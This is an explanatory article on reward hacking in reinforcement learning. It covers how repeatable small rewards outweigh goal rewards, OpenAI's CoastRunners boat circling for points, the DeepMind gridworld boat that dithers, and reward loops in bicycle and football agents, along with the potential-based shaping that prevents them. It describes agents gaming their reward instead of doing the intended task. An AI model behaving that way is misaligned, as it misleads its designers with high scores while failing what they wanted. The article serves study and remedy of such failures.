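# Reward hacking caused by misjudging how small rewards add up

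## Rewards, sums and what the designer has to estimate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. People choose what earns the reward, and if they choose badly, the program can score high while doing poorly at the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. This sometimes happens because the program maximises the sum of its rewards over a whole run, while its designers often judge each reward separately. A reward that looks negligible at any one step can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. The best-known case is a boat in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing the course.

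### What the agent maximises

The learner is called the *agent*. At each time step it observes the *state* of its surroundings, chooses an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and enters a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. An *episode* is one run of the task, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, from the start to an end state or a time limit. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018) define the agent's aim as maximizing the expected *return*. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of all future rewards.

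Usually a *discount factor*, written γ, enters the sum. It is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

One of the textbook's exercises has γ = 0.5 and an episode with five rewards: −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. Their undiscounted sum is 12. With discounting they contribute −1, 1, 1.5, 0.375 and 0.125, so the return is 2. An agent with γ = 0, which counts only the next reward, would avoid the first step if another action gave zero reward. At γ = 0.5 the same step leads to a return of 2 and is better than doing nothing. A state's *value* is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards, which may differ widely from the reward it receives there.

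The discount factor also determines how much a repeated reward adds up to. A reward of 1 on every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A designer who raises γ from 0.5 to 0.99, perhaps to make the agent more far-sighted, makes the return from any such constant reward fifty times larger relative to a single immediate reward, without changing the reward itself.

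### Why designers add small rewards

The *task metric* measures what the designer wants, such as laps completed or games won. The designer could simply use it as the reward, but *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) explains that such a reward is often sparse (1 on success and 0 otherwise), which many algorithms find hard to learn from. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, and the return is the plain sum of these rewards. After a good deal of training, the robot is no better at escaping. If it never finds the exit, every attempt returns 0, so the algorithm can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. If it does escape, the return is 1 whether it took twenty steps or twenty thousand, so it gets no extra reward for escaping faster.

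Discounting fixes the second fault. At γ = 0.99, an escape on the twentieth step gives a return of about 0.83, and one on the two-hundredth gives about 0.14. Discounting doesn't help a robot that has never found the exit, so designers turn to a denser *proxy reward*, a reward used in place of the task metric. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes reward design as an expert replacing a sparse original reward with a crafted one that speeds up learning. The substitute often contains a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for partial progress, such as a little for each metre nearer the exit. One restricted kind, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but shaping rewards that designers add by feel have no such guarantee.

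*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between using reward to define the task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. A single number serves both purposes, and the algorithm adds up all the reward without distinguishing one from the other.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods in which a language model writes and revises the reward, describes the same dilemma. At one extreme are rewards that are easy to optimise but may bias the objective, and at the other are well-aligned rewards that are too sparse to learn from. Designers usually search between them by trial and error. Most of the reward programs in that comparison are weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mostly tune the weights. The problem usually arises in this form, with several *reward terms* and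 a weight for each that a person or language model has to pick. Many researchers never have to pick a weight. Roy (2024) remarks in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most published work uses benchmarks with ready-made rewards, and that the difficulty appears when someone builds a system for a real application.

### Sutton and Barto's warning

Sutton and Barto's textbook advises against adding small rewards for intermediate steps. The reward, they write, should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for taking pieces or controlling the centre, it might find ways to do those things without winning, such as taking pieces even when that loses the game. Knowledge about how to play should go into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of the values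 of states.

A small bonus for each capture can make a loss worth more than a win. Suppose a chess agent receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the designer adds 0.2 for each captured piece, with no discounting. Each capture is worth only a fifth of a win, but the opponent has fifteen pieces that can be captured, including pawns. An agent that captures twelve of them and loses collects 12 × 0.2 − 1 = 1.4, while one that captures a single piece and wins quickly collects 1.2. When the agent can capture most of the pieces and still win, it will do both, and the designer may notice only that the games run long. The problem becomes obvious in positions where the agent has to choose between capturing more pieces and winning.

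The advice seems hard to follow, since Sutton and Barto depart from it themselves. Booth and colleagues point out in a footnote that, for one agent in the same textbook, Sutton and Barto add a bonus to the reward to encourage exploration. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still gives similar advice. It recommends basing reward terms on objectives that the designer has stated, rather than on shaped intermediate behaviours, to reduce reward hacking. This does not solve the sparse-reward problem, and in practice people still add small rewards and need to know what those rewards add up to.

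### Two readings of one number

A person can read a reward of 0.2 as a rating that means the current moment is slightly good. Abel and colleagues note that economics, psychology and biology commonly treat reward this way, as a stand-in for the *immediate* worth of a state of affairs. A person can also read 0.2 as an amount added to a running total, and only this reading describes what the algorithm does with it.

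Another example from Sutton and Barto shows how much reward and value can differ. An agent moves about a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9. Any action taken on square A gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a square on the bottom edge. Any action on square B gives 5 and moves it to the middle of the grid. Bumping into the edge gives −1, and every other action gives 0. If the rewards are read as ratings, A is twice as good as B, but for an agent that moves at random, the value of A is 8.8 and that of B is 5.3. A's value is lower than its reward because the agent lands beside the edge, where random moves soon incur penalties.

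The values change once the agent learns to play the grid well. From the square where A sends it, the agent can return to A in four moves, so it collects 10 on every fifth step indefinitely, and the value of A becomes 10/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4. Starting on B, it collects 5, walks to A in four moves and joins the same circuit, for a value of about 19.4. B is now worth about four-fifths as much as A, although its reward is only half as large. Only the policy changed, not the rewards, so a designer who had worked out the totals for a clumsy agent would have the wrong totals for a skilled one.

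Booth and colleagues watched experts design rewards for a small grid game about eating and drinking, and found that most of them wrote the rewards as ratings. Under one such reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

### The mistake, stated exactly

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return of a policy π in a form that makes the designer's task plain:

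$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F is the discounted number of times the policy does so. For the skilled agent starting on square A, the discounted number of visits to A is 1 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ + … = 2.44. Multiplying this by 10 gives the 24.4 from before.

The designer chooses R but not F, which depends on the policy that training on R produces. Choosing a weight for a reward term therefore means estimating how often the agent will receive that reward under a policy that does not exist yet and that the weight itself will help shape. The mistake lies in this estimate. The designer knows every reward term but misjudges the total reward each will give under the behaviour the agent finds. In the chess example, the designer knew about the reward for captures but had pictured a normal game with a few captures, rather than the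 games an agent would play with that reward in place.

Skalse and colleagues show how hard it is to choose a proxy so good that no estimate is necessary. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies alike or one of them ranks all policies equally. This standard is strict because it counts conflicts even between policies that no training run would ever reach. A proxy that fails it can still be good enough if its totals put the policies that training is likely to produce in the right order, but the designer has to estimate those totals to know whether they do.

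### Failures that look similar

An agent can also score high while doing badly for other reasons, which need different remedies. In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, for instance by overwriting the memory register that stores it. Calculating more accurately how the reward terms add up would not help, because the agent no longer earns its score through them. Skalse and colleagues consider this distinction somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever its effects show up in the state.

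Software bugs are a separate problem. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, that started cartwheeling and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Once a simulator fails, its rewards may be unrelated to anything the designer assigned a value to, and the designer has to fix the code.

A designer may also leave out an objective. *RDA* (2026), which presents a system for automated reward design, gives the example of a robot that is rewarded mainly for getting an object to its goal and may throw the object rather than deliver it safely. If careful handling is not rewarded, changing the existing weights will not reliably produce it, and the designer has to add a term. Omission is not always harmful. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a household wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic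 and the bedroom never ranks a worse result above a better one, but one that rewards only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A misjudged sum can cause the same failure as an omission. The robot's reward may include a term for careful handling whose weight is so small that throwing still gives the highest total.

Finally, an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an agent in a video game earns reward for reaching a coin, and the coin is at the far right of every training level. Running to the right and fetching the coin earn the same return in training, so the agent may learn either. If the coin is then placed somewhere else, an agent that learned to run right will run past it. The designer set the coin's reward correctly, so the remedy is to vary the coin's position during training.

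## The racing boat that circled for points

The boat comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short OpenAI post that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published in December 2016. OpenAI had recently started experimenting with Universe, its software for training and evaluating agents. One of the games was CoastRunners, in which the player races a speedboat around a course against other boats.

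### What OpenAI reported

Most people who play CoastRunners think the goal is to finish the boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of reinforcement learning systems on racing games, and assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. This was a natural assumption, because a boat that gets further along the route passes more targets and so should hit more of them.

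The assumption fails because the targets come back. OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track. Even so, according to OpenAI, circling earned a higher score than a boat could get by completing the course normally, and the agent's average score was 20 percent above that of human players.

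On a benchmark that reported only scores, this agent would have seemed to race somewhat better than people, and nobody could have told from its score that the boat was circling in a lagoon.

Clark and Amodei don't give enough detail for readers to recalculate how the rewards add up. They don't say what a target is worth, how long it takes to reappear, how long an episode lasts or whether crossing the finish line earns anything. They also don't give the learning algorithm, the discount factor, the number of people who played or the number of training runs that ended in the lagoon.

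The most important unknown is whether finishing the race earned a bonus. If it did, the agent gave up the bonus because circling in the lagoon earned more, and the boat is a clear example of small rewards adding up to more than a large one. If it didn't, the failure came partly from leaving what people cared about out of the reward. OpenAI's remark that the game doesn't directly reward progress makes the second reading more likely but doesn't confirm it. On either reading, circling wins only because the repeated targets add up to more than the targets along the course.

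It is also unclear how the agent came to circle. An outside observer can compare the total scores for circling and racing, but a learning agent mostly repeats whatever has scored points so far. If the boat happened to enter the lagoon early in training and scored there, the algorithm would have reinforced the turning long before the boat had finished enough races for a comparison. OpenAI's claim about the scores suggests that longer training would not have helped, since circling scored more than racing.

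### A copy small enough to check

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) recreated the problem in worlds small enough for a reader to count every reward. A gridworld is a small board of square tiles on which the agent moves one tile at a time. Each one gives the agent a reward and has a separate *performance function*, which the agent never sees and which serves as the task metric.

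In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and all the arrows point clockwise. An episode lasts 100 steps. Performance is the boat's clockwise movement minus its counter-clockwise movement. The designers want fast laps, but Leike and colleagues state that the boat can earn the same reward by stepping back and forth on one arrow.

In DeepMind's published code, *ai_safety_gridworlds*, the track is a ring of eight tiles around a single block of wall, with an arrow in the middle of each side and a plain tile at each corner. The boat starts in the top left corner. The code also deducts 1 point for every step. Every episode runs for the full 100 steps, so this deduction always totals 100 points and can't favour one behaviour over another.

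An honest lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, which earns 12 points, or 3 for every two steps. A boat that steps from its corner onto the first arrow and then back also earns 3 for every two steps, because the step onto the arrow is clockwise and the step back costs nothing extra. Over a whole episode, both boats enter an arrow 50 times, and both have a return of

$$50 \times 3 - 100 = 50$$

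The code includes a recorded demonstration of the race run as intended, in which the boat completes twelve and a half laps in 100 moves. Its return is 50 and its performance is 100. The boat that steps back and forth also gets a return of 50, but its performance is 0 because each backward step cancels a forward one.

No behaviour can return more than 50, because arrows and corners alternate around the ring and the boat can land on an arrow at most every second step. Many routes reach this maximum, since a boat on an arrow can go on or turn back and still be on an arrow two steps later. These routes all collect their rewards on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so they remain tied under any discount factor.

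| Behaviour over 100 steps | Arrows entered clockwise | Return | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps throughout | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Back and forth on one arrow | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Coin toss at each arrow: go on or turn back | 50 | 50 | 50 on average |
| Two moves into the wall, then laps | 49 | 47 | 96 |

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on this track, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learns only from what its current policy does, while Rainbow can also learn from stored experience of its earlier policies. Both used a small neural network and a discount factor of 0.99. Each trained for a million steps, or 10,000 episodes, from 20 random starting points. The researchers then removed the worst-performing quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C tended to be unstable. Both agents learned to collect a high reward while performing badly. The researchers write that the agents "dither" instead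 of completing the race.

The tie alone doesn't explain this result, because an indifferent agent that tossed a coin at every arrow would still make about six laps' worth of net progress. The agent probably dithers because dithering is easier to learn. To complete laps, it has to know the right move on all eight tiles, but to dither it only has to know the right move on two. Mistakes on the unfamiliar tiles also lose points. As the last row of the table shows, a boat that wastes two moves against the wall and then races perfectly returns 47, less than a flawless ditherer. So a slightly clumsy racer gets less reward than a flawless ditherer but scores higher on the performance function. This makes the reward hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term, even though the best racer and the best ditherer earn the same reward.

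Leike and colleagues say the loophole exists because the reward is not potential-based. The boat earns 3 points for moving onto the arrow and doesn't lose them when it moves back.

In CoastRunners the cheat scored higher than racing, but in the gridworld copy the two earn the same reward, so a slight change to the reward is enough to make racing the better choice. A later extension of the code, *ai safety gridworlds*, has an optional penalty for visiting the same tile repeatedly. Suppose the penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each move onto a tile that the boat has already visited. In 100 steps, a boat on honest laps incurs it 93 times and a boat that goes back and forth incurs it 99 times, so laps earn slightly more. A penalty this small would not have changed the boat's behaviour in CoastRunners, where a penalty would have had to remove a sixth of the agent's score just to bring it down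 to the human average.

### Who misjudged what

Some writers change who made the mistake when they retell the CoastRunners story. In a post on specification gaming (another name for reward hacking), DeepMind (2020) uses the story as an example of poorly designed reward shaping. In this version, the agent got a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which changed the best policy from racing to going in circles. A reader would conclude that a designer had added this reward and misjudged how much it would add up to.

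In OpenAI's first-hand account, by contrast, the points were already part of the game, which outsiders had written for people to play. In a copy of OpenAI's post on Longterm Wiki, the link leads to a LongAnimals game on Kongregate, a website for browser games. Other retellings contain less important errors. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), from a textbook on value alignment, correctly explains that the researchers used the built-in score as a proxy for winning, but it wrongly calls CoastRunners an Atari game. Another version of Skalse and colleagues' paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, opens with a boat that collects "powerups".

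If OpenAI's account is right, nobody there chose the value of a target, so the boat is a weaker example of a designer getting a weight wrong. It is still an example of misjudging how rewards add up, because designers have to estimate how often the agent will hit each target whether they adopt a score or write one. OpenAI's assumption seems reasonable if you picture the boat hitting each target once as it passes. Clark and Amodei mention no calculation behind the assumption.

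The game's designers may not have misjudged anything. Their score only had to work for human players, most of whom want to finish the race. Among such players, the number of targets hit may be a fairly good measure of skill. But OpenAI trained the agent on the score alone, so it had no separate incentive to finish.

Someone could object that the agent did nothing wrong. CoastRunners keeps score in points, and the agent scored higher than people do without breaking the software or tampering with the counter. A human player chasing a high score might be proud of finding the lagoon. But OpenAI says most people understand the goal as finishing the race. The instructions on one games portal, JoriGames' *Coast Runners*, also give the goal as reaching the finish line before the other racers, though this is weak evidence because the portal didn't make the game.

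OpenAI wanted to measure skill at racing, and a boat circling in a lagoon fails at that, whatever the game's makers intended. The same behaviour would do well in a contest for the highest score, so the fault lies in using this score to measure racing skill.

The distinction affects how people classify the case. *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has the label "Specification", for behaviour that doesn't match what the designer intended. That seems right. A machine-generated label on the same entry, for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, fits badly. The boat's only goal was the score, which OpenAI had chosen, and the conflict was between that score and what OpenAI wanted. The machine-generated labels also place the failure after deployment, although it happened in an internal experiment.

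### Is the test unfair to the agent?

The gridworld is open to an objection that applies less strongly to CoastRunners. Leike and colleagues had a good measure of racing, the performance function, but they withheld it from the agents and then marked them down for doing badly on it. They raise the objection themselves, asking how an agent could know that stepping back and forth isn't just as valid a way to earn reward as driving round the track.

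Leike and colleagues accept part of this criticism. A2C and Rainbow have no built-in mechanism for handling such problems, and they write that the poor performance is not the fault of the agents or their settings. They defend the test because it illustrates the typical signs of a misspecified reward, such as dithering, which clearly indicates a loophole, and because it draws attention to the trouble with maximising reward without restriction. Since designers will sometimes get the reward wrong, they want agents that follow the spirit of an objective rather than the letter.

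Leike and colleagues also argue that an agent loses reward if it is clumsy or breaks down when its surroundings change, so training pushes it to improve. An agent with a faulty reward function has no such incentive to correct the fault. The boat that goes back and forth already earns the maximum return, so more training on the same reward will not correct its behavior. They conclude that research on faulty reward functions should perhaps have the higher priority.

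This defends the boat race gridworld well as a warning to designers, but less convincingly as a test of learning algorithms. When laps and dithering earn exactly the same, nothing in the reward could lead an agent to prefer laps, so an agent can pass only by luck or by using something besides the reward. The results for A2C and Rainbow therefore confirm that the loophole works, but we learn little from them about the two algorithms.

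Leike and colleagues think an agent could draw on more than the stated reward. They cite one method in which the agent treats that reward as evidence of what the designer meant, and asks a person when the meaning is unclear. It would be sensible to ask when two very different ways of spending an episode earn the same reward. In another method they cite, the agent settles for a good-enough reward and chooses partly at random, which reduces the damage when the reward is wrong in only a small fraction of states. The coin toss in the table shows roughly what randomness alone achieves on this track, which is half the performance of racing as intended, with no loss of reward.

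They also set rules for what would count as a solution. An agent would not count as progress if its designers had looked at the performance function during training, because the method has to work on other problems too. People may give the agent advice or demonstrations, but not feedback on how it behaves in the world where the researchers evaluate it.

### The remedies OpenAI proposed

Besides taking care when designing rewards, Clark and Amodei suggest several lines of research. They report no trial of any of them on CoastRunners.

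An agent could learn by imitating people doing the task, so that nobody has to specify a reward directly. Since the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, the agent would too. Researchers can try this on the gridworld, because DeepMind published its recorded laps partly for methods that rely on expert demonstrations. However, an agent that only imitates has little reason to race better than the people it copies, which is a drawback if the aim is to find out how good agents can become.

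People could also give feedback, either by judging the quality of whole episodes or by sharing control with the agent. Clark and Amodei think a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. This is plausible for CoastRunners, because a person who watches an entire episode sees at once that the boat isn't racing, but would probably approve of every target hit if asked only about that.

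Their third suggestion is transfer learning, in which the agent trains on many similar games and infers a "common sense" reward for a new one. Most racing games reward finishing, so the inferred reward might give the most weight to finishing and less to the peculiar scoring of CoastRunners. Clark and Amodei think this is closer to how a person would approach the game.

They admit that all these methods may have shortcomings, and describe two for transfer learning. An agent might train on many racing games in which driving off the road carries a small penalty, and then wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher. The second shortcoming arises if a neural network infers the reward. Such networks have adversarial examples, inputs that produce badly wrong outputs, so the inferred reward might be high in situations that correspond to no sensible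 goal. An agent that maximises this reward could end up in such a situation, as the boat ended up in the lagoon.

Leike and colleagues also say that the specification problem would disappear if a system learned a reward that matched the performance function. But an agent can still exploit a learned reward that is slightly wrong in places where people have given too little feedback. They suggest that the system might ask people about hypothetical situations that the agent has not yet visited. For the boat, this would have meant asking people about circling in the lagoon before the agent found it.

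## When a repeatable reward is worth more than finishing

If we know a race's rewards and timings, as we don't for CoastRunners, we can use a few lines of algebra to compare circling with finishing and to work out how large the prize for finishing would have to be to outweigh circling.

A *reward loop* is a sequence of steps that earns a positive total reward and returns the agent to its starting state, where it faces the same choice as before. If going round once was better than leaving, going round again is too, so the agent has no reason to stop until something outside the loop stops it.

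### What a loop pays

Suppose a circuit takes k steps and pays c points on the last of them. A reward at the end of step t arrives after a delay of t steps, so it counts for γᵗ of its face value. (The formula for the return in the first section leaves the first reward undiscounted. That convention would raise every total below by the same factor, 1/γ, and change no comparison.) Let L be the return from circling forever. The first circuit contributes cγᵏ, and then the agent is back where it began, k steps later:

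$$L = c\gamma^k + \gamma^k L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{c\,\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}$$

Let V be the return from ignoring the loop and heading for the finish. An agent that circles once and then leaves gets cγᵏ + γᵏV, which exceeds V exactly when L does. So the designer only has to compare L with V, since the agent never finishes if L is larger.

Without discounting, the total reward from an endless loop grows without limit, so the useful measure is the rate, c/k points per step. When γ is close to 1, L is roughly this rate multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The constant per-step reward from the first section is the case k = 1.

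### A race with ten checkpoints

In a hypothetical 100-step boat race, the boat passes a checkpoint every ten steps and earns 1 point for each. On step 100, it passes the tenth checkpoint and crosses the finish line, which gives it another 10 points and ends the episode. The boat can also circle a 20-step loop beside the start, earning 3 points for each completed lap.

At γ = 0.99, the ten checkpoints are worth 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 6.0. The finishing bonus is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7, so completing the race is worth about 9.7 in total. The loop is worth 3 × 0.818/(1 − 0.818), or about 13.5, so the boat circles instead of finishing.

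Racing is the better choice only if the finishing bonus, after shrinking to 37 percent of its full value, is larger than the gap between 13.5 and 6.0. The bonus would have to be more than 20.4, about twice what the designer offered.

| γ | Race to the finish | Circle forever | Finishing bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | no bonus needed |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 13.5 | 20.4 |
| 0.999 | 18.5 | 148.4 | 153.6 |

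A designer who compares rates could easily miss this. The race earns 20 points in 100 steps, or 0.2 per step, while the loop earns only 0.15. But finishing ends the episode, so a boat that crosses the line gives up every point it could have collected afterwards, and the finishing bonus has to make up for them. Comparing rates would be sound if a new race began as soon as the old one ended and all the points went into one total.

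A longer horizon makes the error worse. Finishing the race is worth at most 20 points, whatever the discount factor γ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 slightly less than doubles the value of racing, but it multiplies the value of circling by eleven.

Time limits have the same effect. With no discounting and a limit of 100 steps, the boat can complete five circuits for 15 points, which is less than it would earn by racing. A limit of 140 steps allows seven circuits for 21 points, which is more than racing earns, and a limit of 10,000 steps allows 1,500 points. A designer who tested the reward in short episodes would see the boat race properly and might then lengthen the episodes without suspecting a problem.

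Lowering γ stops the circling, but only below about 0.934. At γ = 0.93, the finishing bonus is worth less than a hundredth of a point, so the boat races for the next checkpoint and the finish has almost no effect on its choices. Cutting the loop's reward from 3 points to 2 also stops the circling at γ = 0.99. But if someone later raises γ to 0.999, the loop is again worth more than the race, at 99 points against 18.5.

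### The bicycle and the footballer

Two early failures of shaping rewards had this structure. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article Randløv (1998) wrote for a Danish physics magazine, shows how hard balancing alone was. The agent controlled the torque on the handlebars and could lean a little to either side, and its only signal was a punishment for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it learned. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was seven metres. At this stage, a reward for reaching a distant goal would have taught the agent nothing.

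*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, reports that Randløv and Alstrøm tried to help an agent reach its goal by rewarding it for getting closer, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. *Reward Shaping*, a set of study notes by FF (2021), adds that riding away from the goal carried no penalty, so each loop earned the agent more reward.

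Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 20 metres across brings the bicycle about 20 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it the same distance away on the other, so each lap earns 20 points. Without discounting, the total exceeds that of the straight ride on the fifty-first lap. As in the race, the loop earns less per metre than the direct route but more in total, because it can be repeated indefinitely.

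*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on navigation, gives the general result. On any closed path, the gains and losses in progress are equal. If only the gains are rewarded, the reward for each lap is half the total movement in the progress score, counting both increases and decreases. The natural fix is to penalize riding away as much as riding closer is rewarded, which brings the total reward for every lap to zero.

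Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the case differently, with an extra reward for balancing that added up until it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. In this version, the agent goes in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. A balancing reward would cause the problem, since the agent would collect it on every step for as long as the bicycle stays up. But in Randløv's own article, the agent learns to balance purely from punishment, which makes the progress version more believable. The two versions need different fixes, because penalizing the agent for riding away from the goal would not affect a reward for staying upright.

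Harutyunyan and colleagues also built a small version of the bicycle problem. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid and gets a positive reward for reaching the bottom right corner. A designer adds 1 point for every move right or down, since those moves lead towards the goal. The discount factor is 0.99, and an episode ends at the goal or after 10,000 steps. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the added points got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had found a reward loop.

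Harutyunyan and colleagues don't describe the loop, but several are possible. The direct route takes about forty moves, and its added points are worth about 32. Stepping right and then left repeatedly is worth about 50. The rule also rewards the action itself, whether or not the agent moves. If a move into the edge of the grid leaves the agent where it is, pushing right against the right-hand edge earns 1 point on every step, or 99 in all. The reward at the goal would have to be larger than 99 for the direct route to be worth more.

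*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a robot footballer that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to keep touching it. The reward looks sensible because contact with the ball is useful in football, but the robot can earn it again within a step or two. Suppose a goal is worth 1 point and a touch is worth 0.05. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot that touches the ball on every second step collects a discounted total of about 2.5 points, so it would do better to keep dribbling than to score immediately.

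### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues traced such failures to the form of the shaping reward and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. The theorem states that if the potentials are bounded, and episodes either go on forever or end in states with a potential of zero, this extra reward leaves the best policies exactly as they were. The potentials can be as misleading as you like.

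The proof, which *PhysEDA* (2026) writes out step by step, consists of adding up the extra rewards. This time it is simpler to leave the first reward undiscounted, as in the first section. Over T steps, from state s₀ to state s_T, the sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

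The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second step subtracts it. Every later potential cancels the same way, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. The last term is zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential, and γᵀ shrinks it to zero if the episode never ends. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

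Individual steps in a loop can still give a positive shaping reward. Suppose the boat starts a 20-step circuit at potential 0, reaches a stretch with potential 3 on the tenth step, stays there for nine more steps and returns to 0 on the twentieth. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 on the tenth step, −0.03 on each of the next nine and −3 on the last. The discounted total is exactly zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. The theorem shows instead that an agent can't raise its return by looping.

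Unlike in the bicycle example, a loop can give a small positive reward each time and still be worth less than finishing. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the potentials are negative and rise towards zero at the goal, and a six-step loop can give up to about 0.06 each time. If the agent repeats the loop forever, these rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), the same total shaping reward it would get by going to the goal, but it never gets the reward for arriving.

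Under this scheme, the reward for a single step can look like a mistake to a designer who reads rewards as ratings. With the same negative potentials, an agent that dies receives −Φ(s) on its last step, which is larger the further the agent is from the goal. But over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total from shaping, so only the task reward distinguishes them.

### Why the form has to be a difference

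Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based rewards are the only additions certain to be safe when the designer knows nothing about how the task works. Any other extra reward will make a poor policy score best in some possible task, although it may be harmless in the task at hand.

In another experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues, an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart got a small extra reward for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This reward wasn't potential-based and the agent could collect it repeatedly, but it did much less damage than in the grid because the task was to carry on for as long as possible. It still distorted the task slightly, since an agent that keeps the pole perfectly upright never earns the extra reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theory to such cases by working out every change of reward that preserves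 the best policies in a given task.

A newer result is closer to designers' practice of keeping a progress score and rewarding the agent according to it. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) train agents on long visual tasks with a score that runs from 0 to 1 as the agent completes subgoals. Their supplement considers any reward F(φ, ψ) that depends only on the score before a step, φ, and the score after it, ψ. They call the reward *loop-neutral* if its undiscounted sum is zero over every sequence of scores that returns to its starting value. They prove that a reward is loop-neutral if and only if it has the form h(ψ) − h(φ) for some function h.

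Differences of this kind sum to zero around a loop. Proving the converse takes only three loops. Let h(x) be F(0, x), the reward for going directly from a score of 0 to x.

1. Staying at 0 is a loop of one step, so F(0, 0) = 0.
2. Going from 0 to x and back pays h(x) + F(x, 0), which must be zero. So falling from x to 0 has to cost exactly h(x).
3. Going from 0 to φ, then to ψ, then back to 0 pays h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ), which must also be zero. Rearranging gives F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ).

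The bicycle agent was stuck in the second loop. If an agent can lose progress and regain it, a designer creates a reward loop by rewarding progress without deducting the same amount for losing it.

Rewarding an agent with its current score at every step fails even sooner, because the agent can keep collecting reward without making progress. Chen and colleagues compare an agent that quickly completes everything except the final answer and then waits with one that progresses steadily and finishes on the last step. With ten equal subgoals and 32 steps, the agent that waits holds a score of 0.9 throughout and collects 28.8, while the one that finishes collects 16.5. If the reward is only the change in score at each step, the agent that waits collects 0.9 and the one that finishes collects 1.

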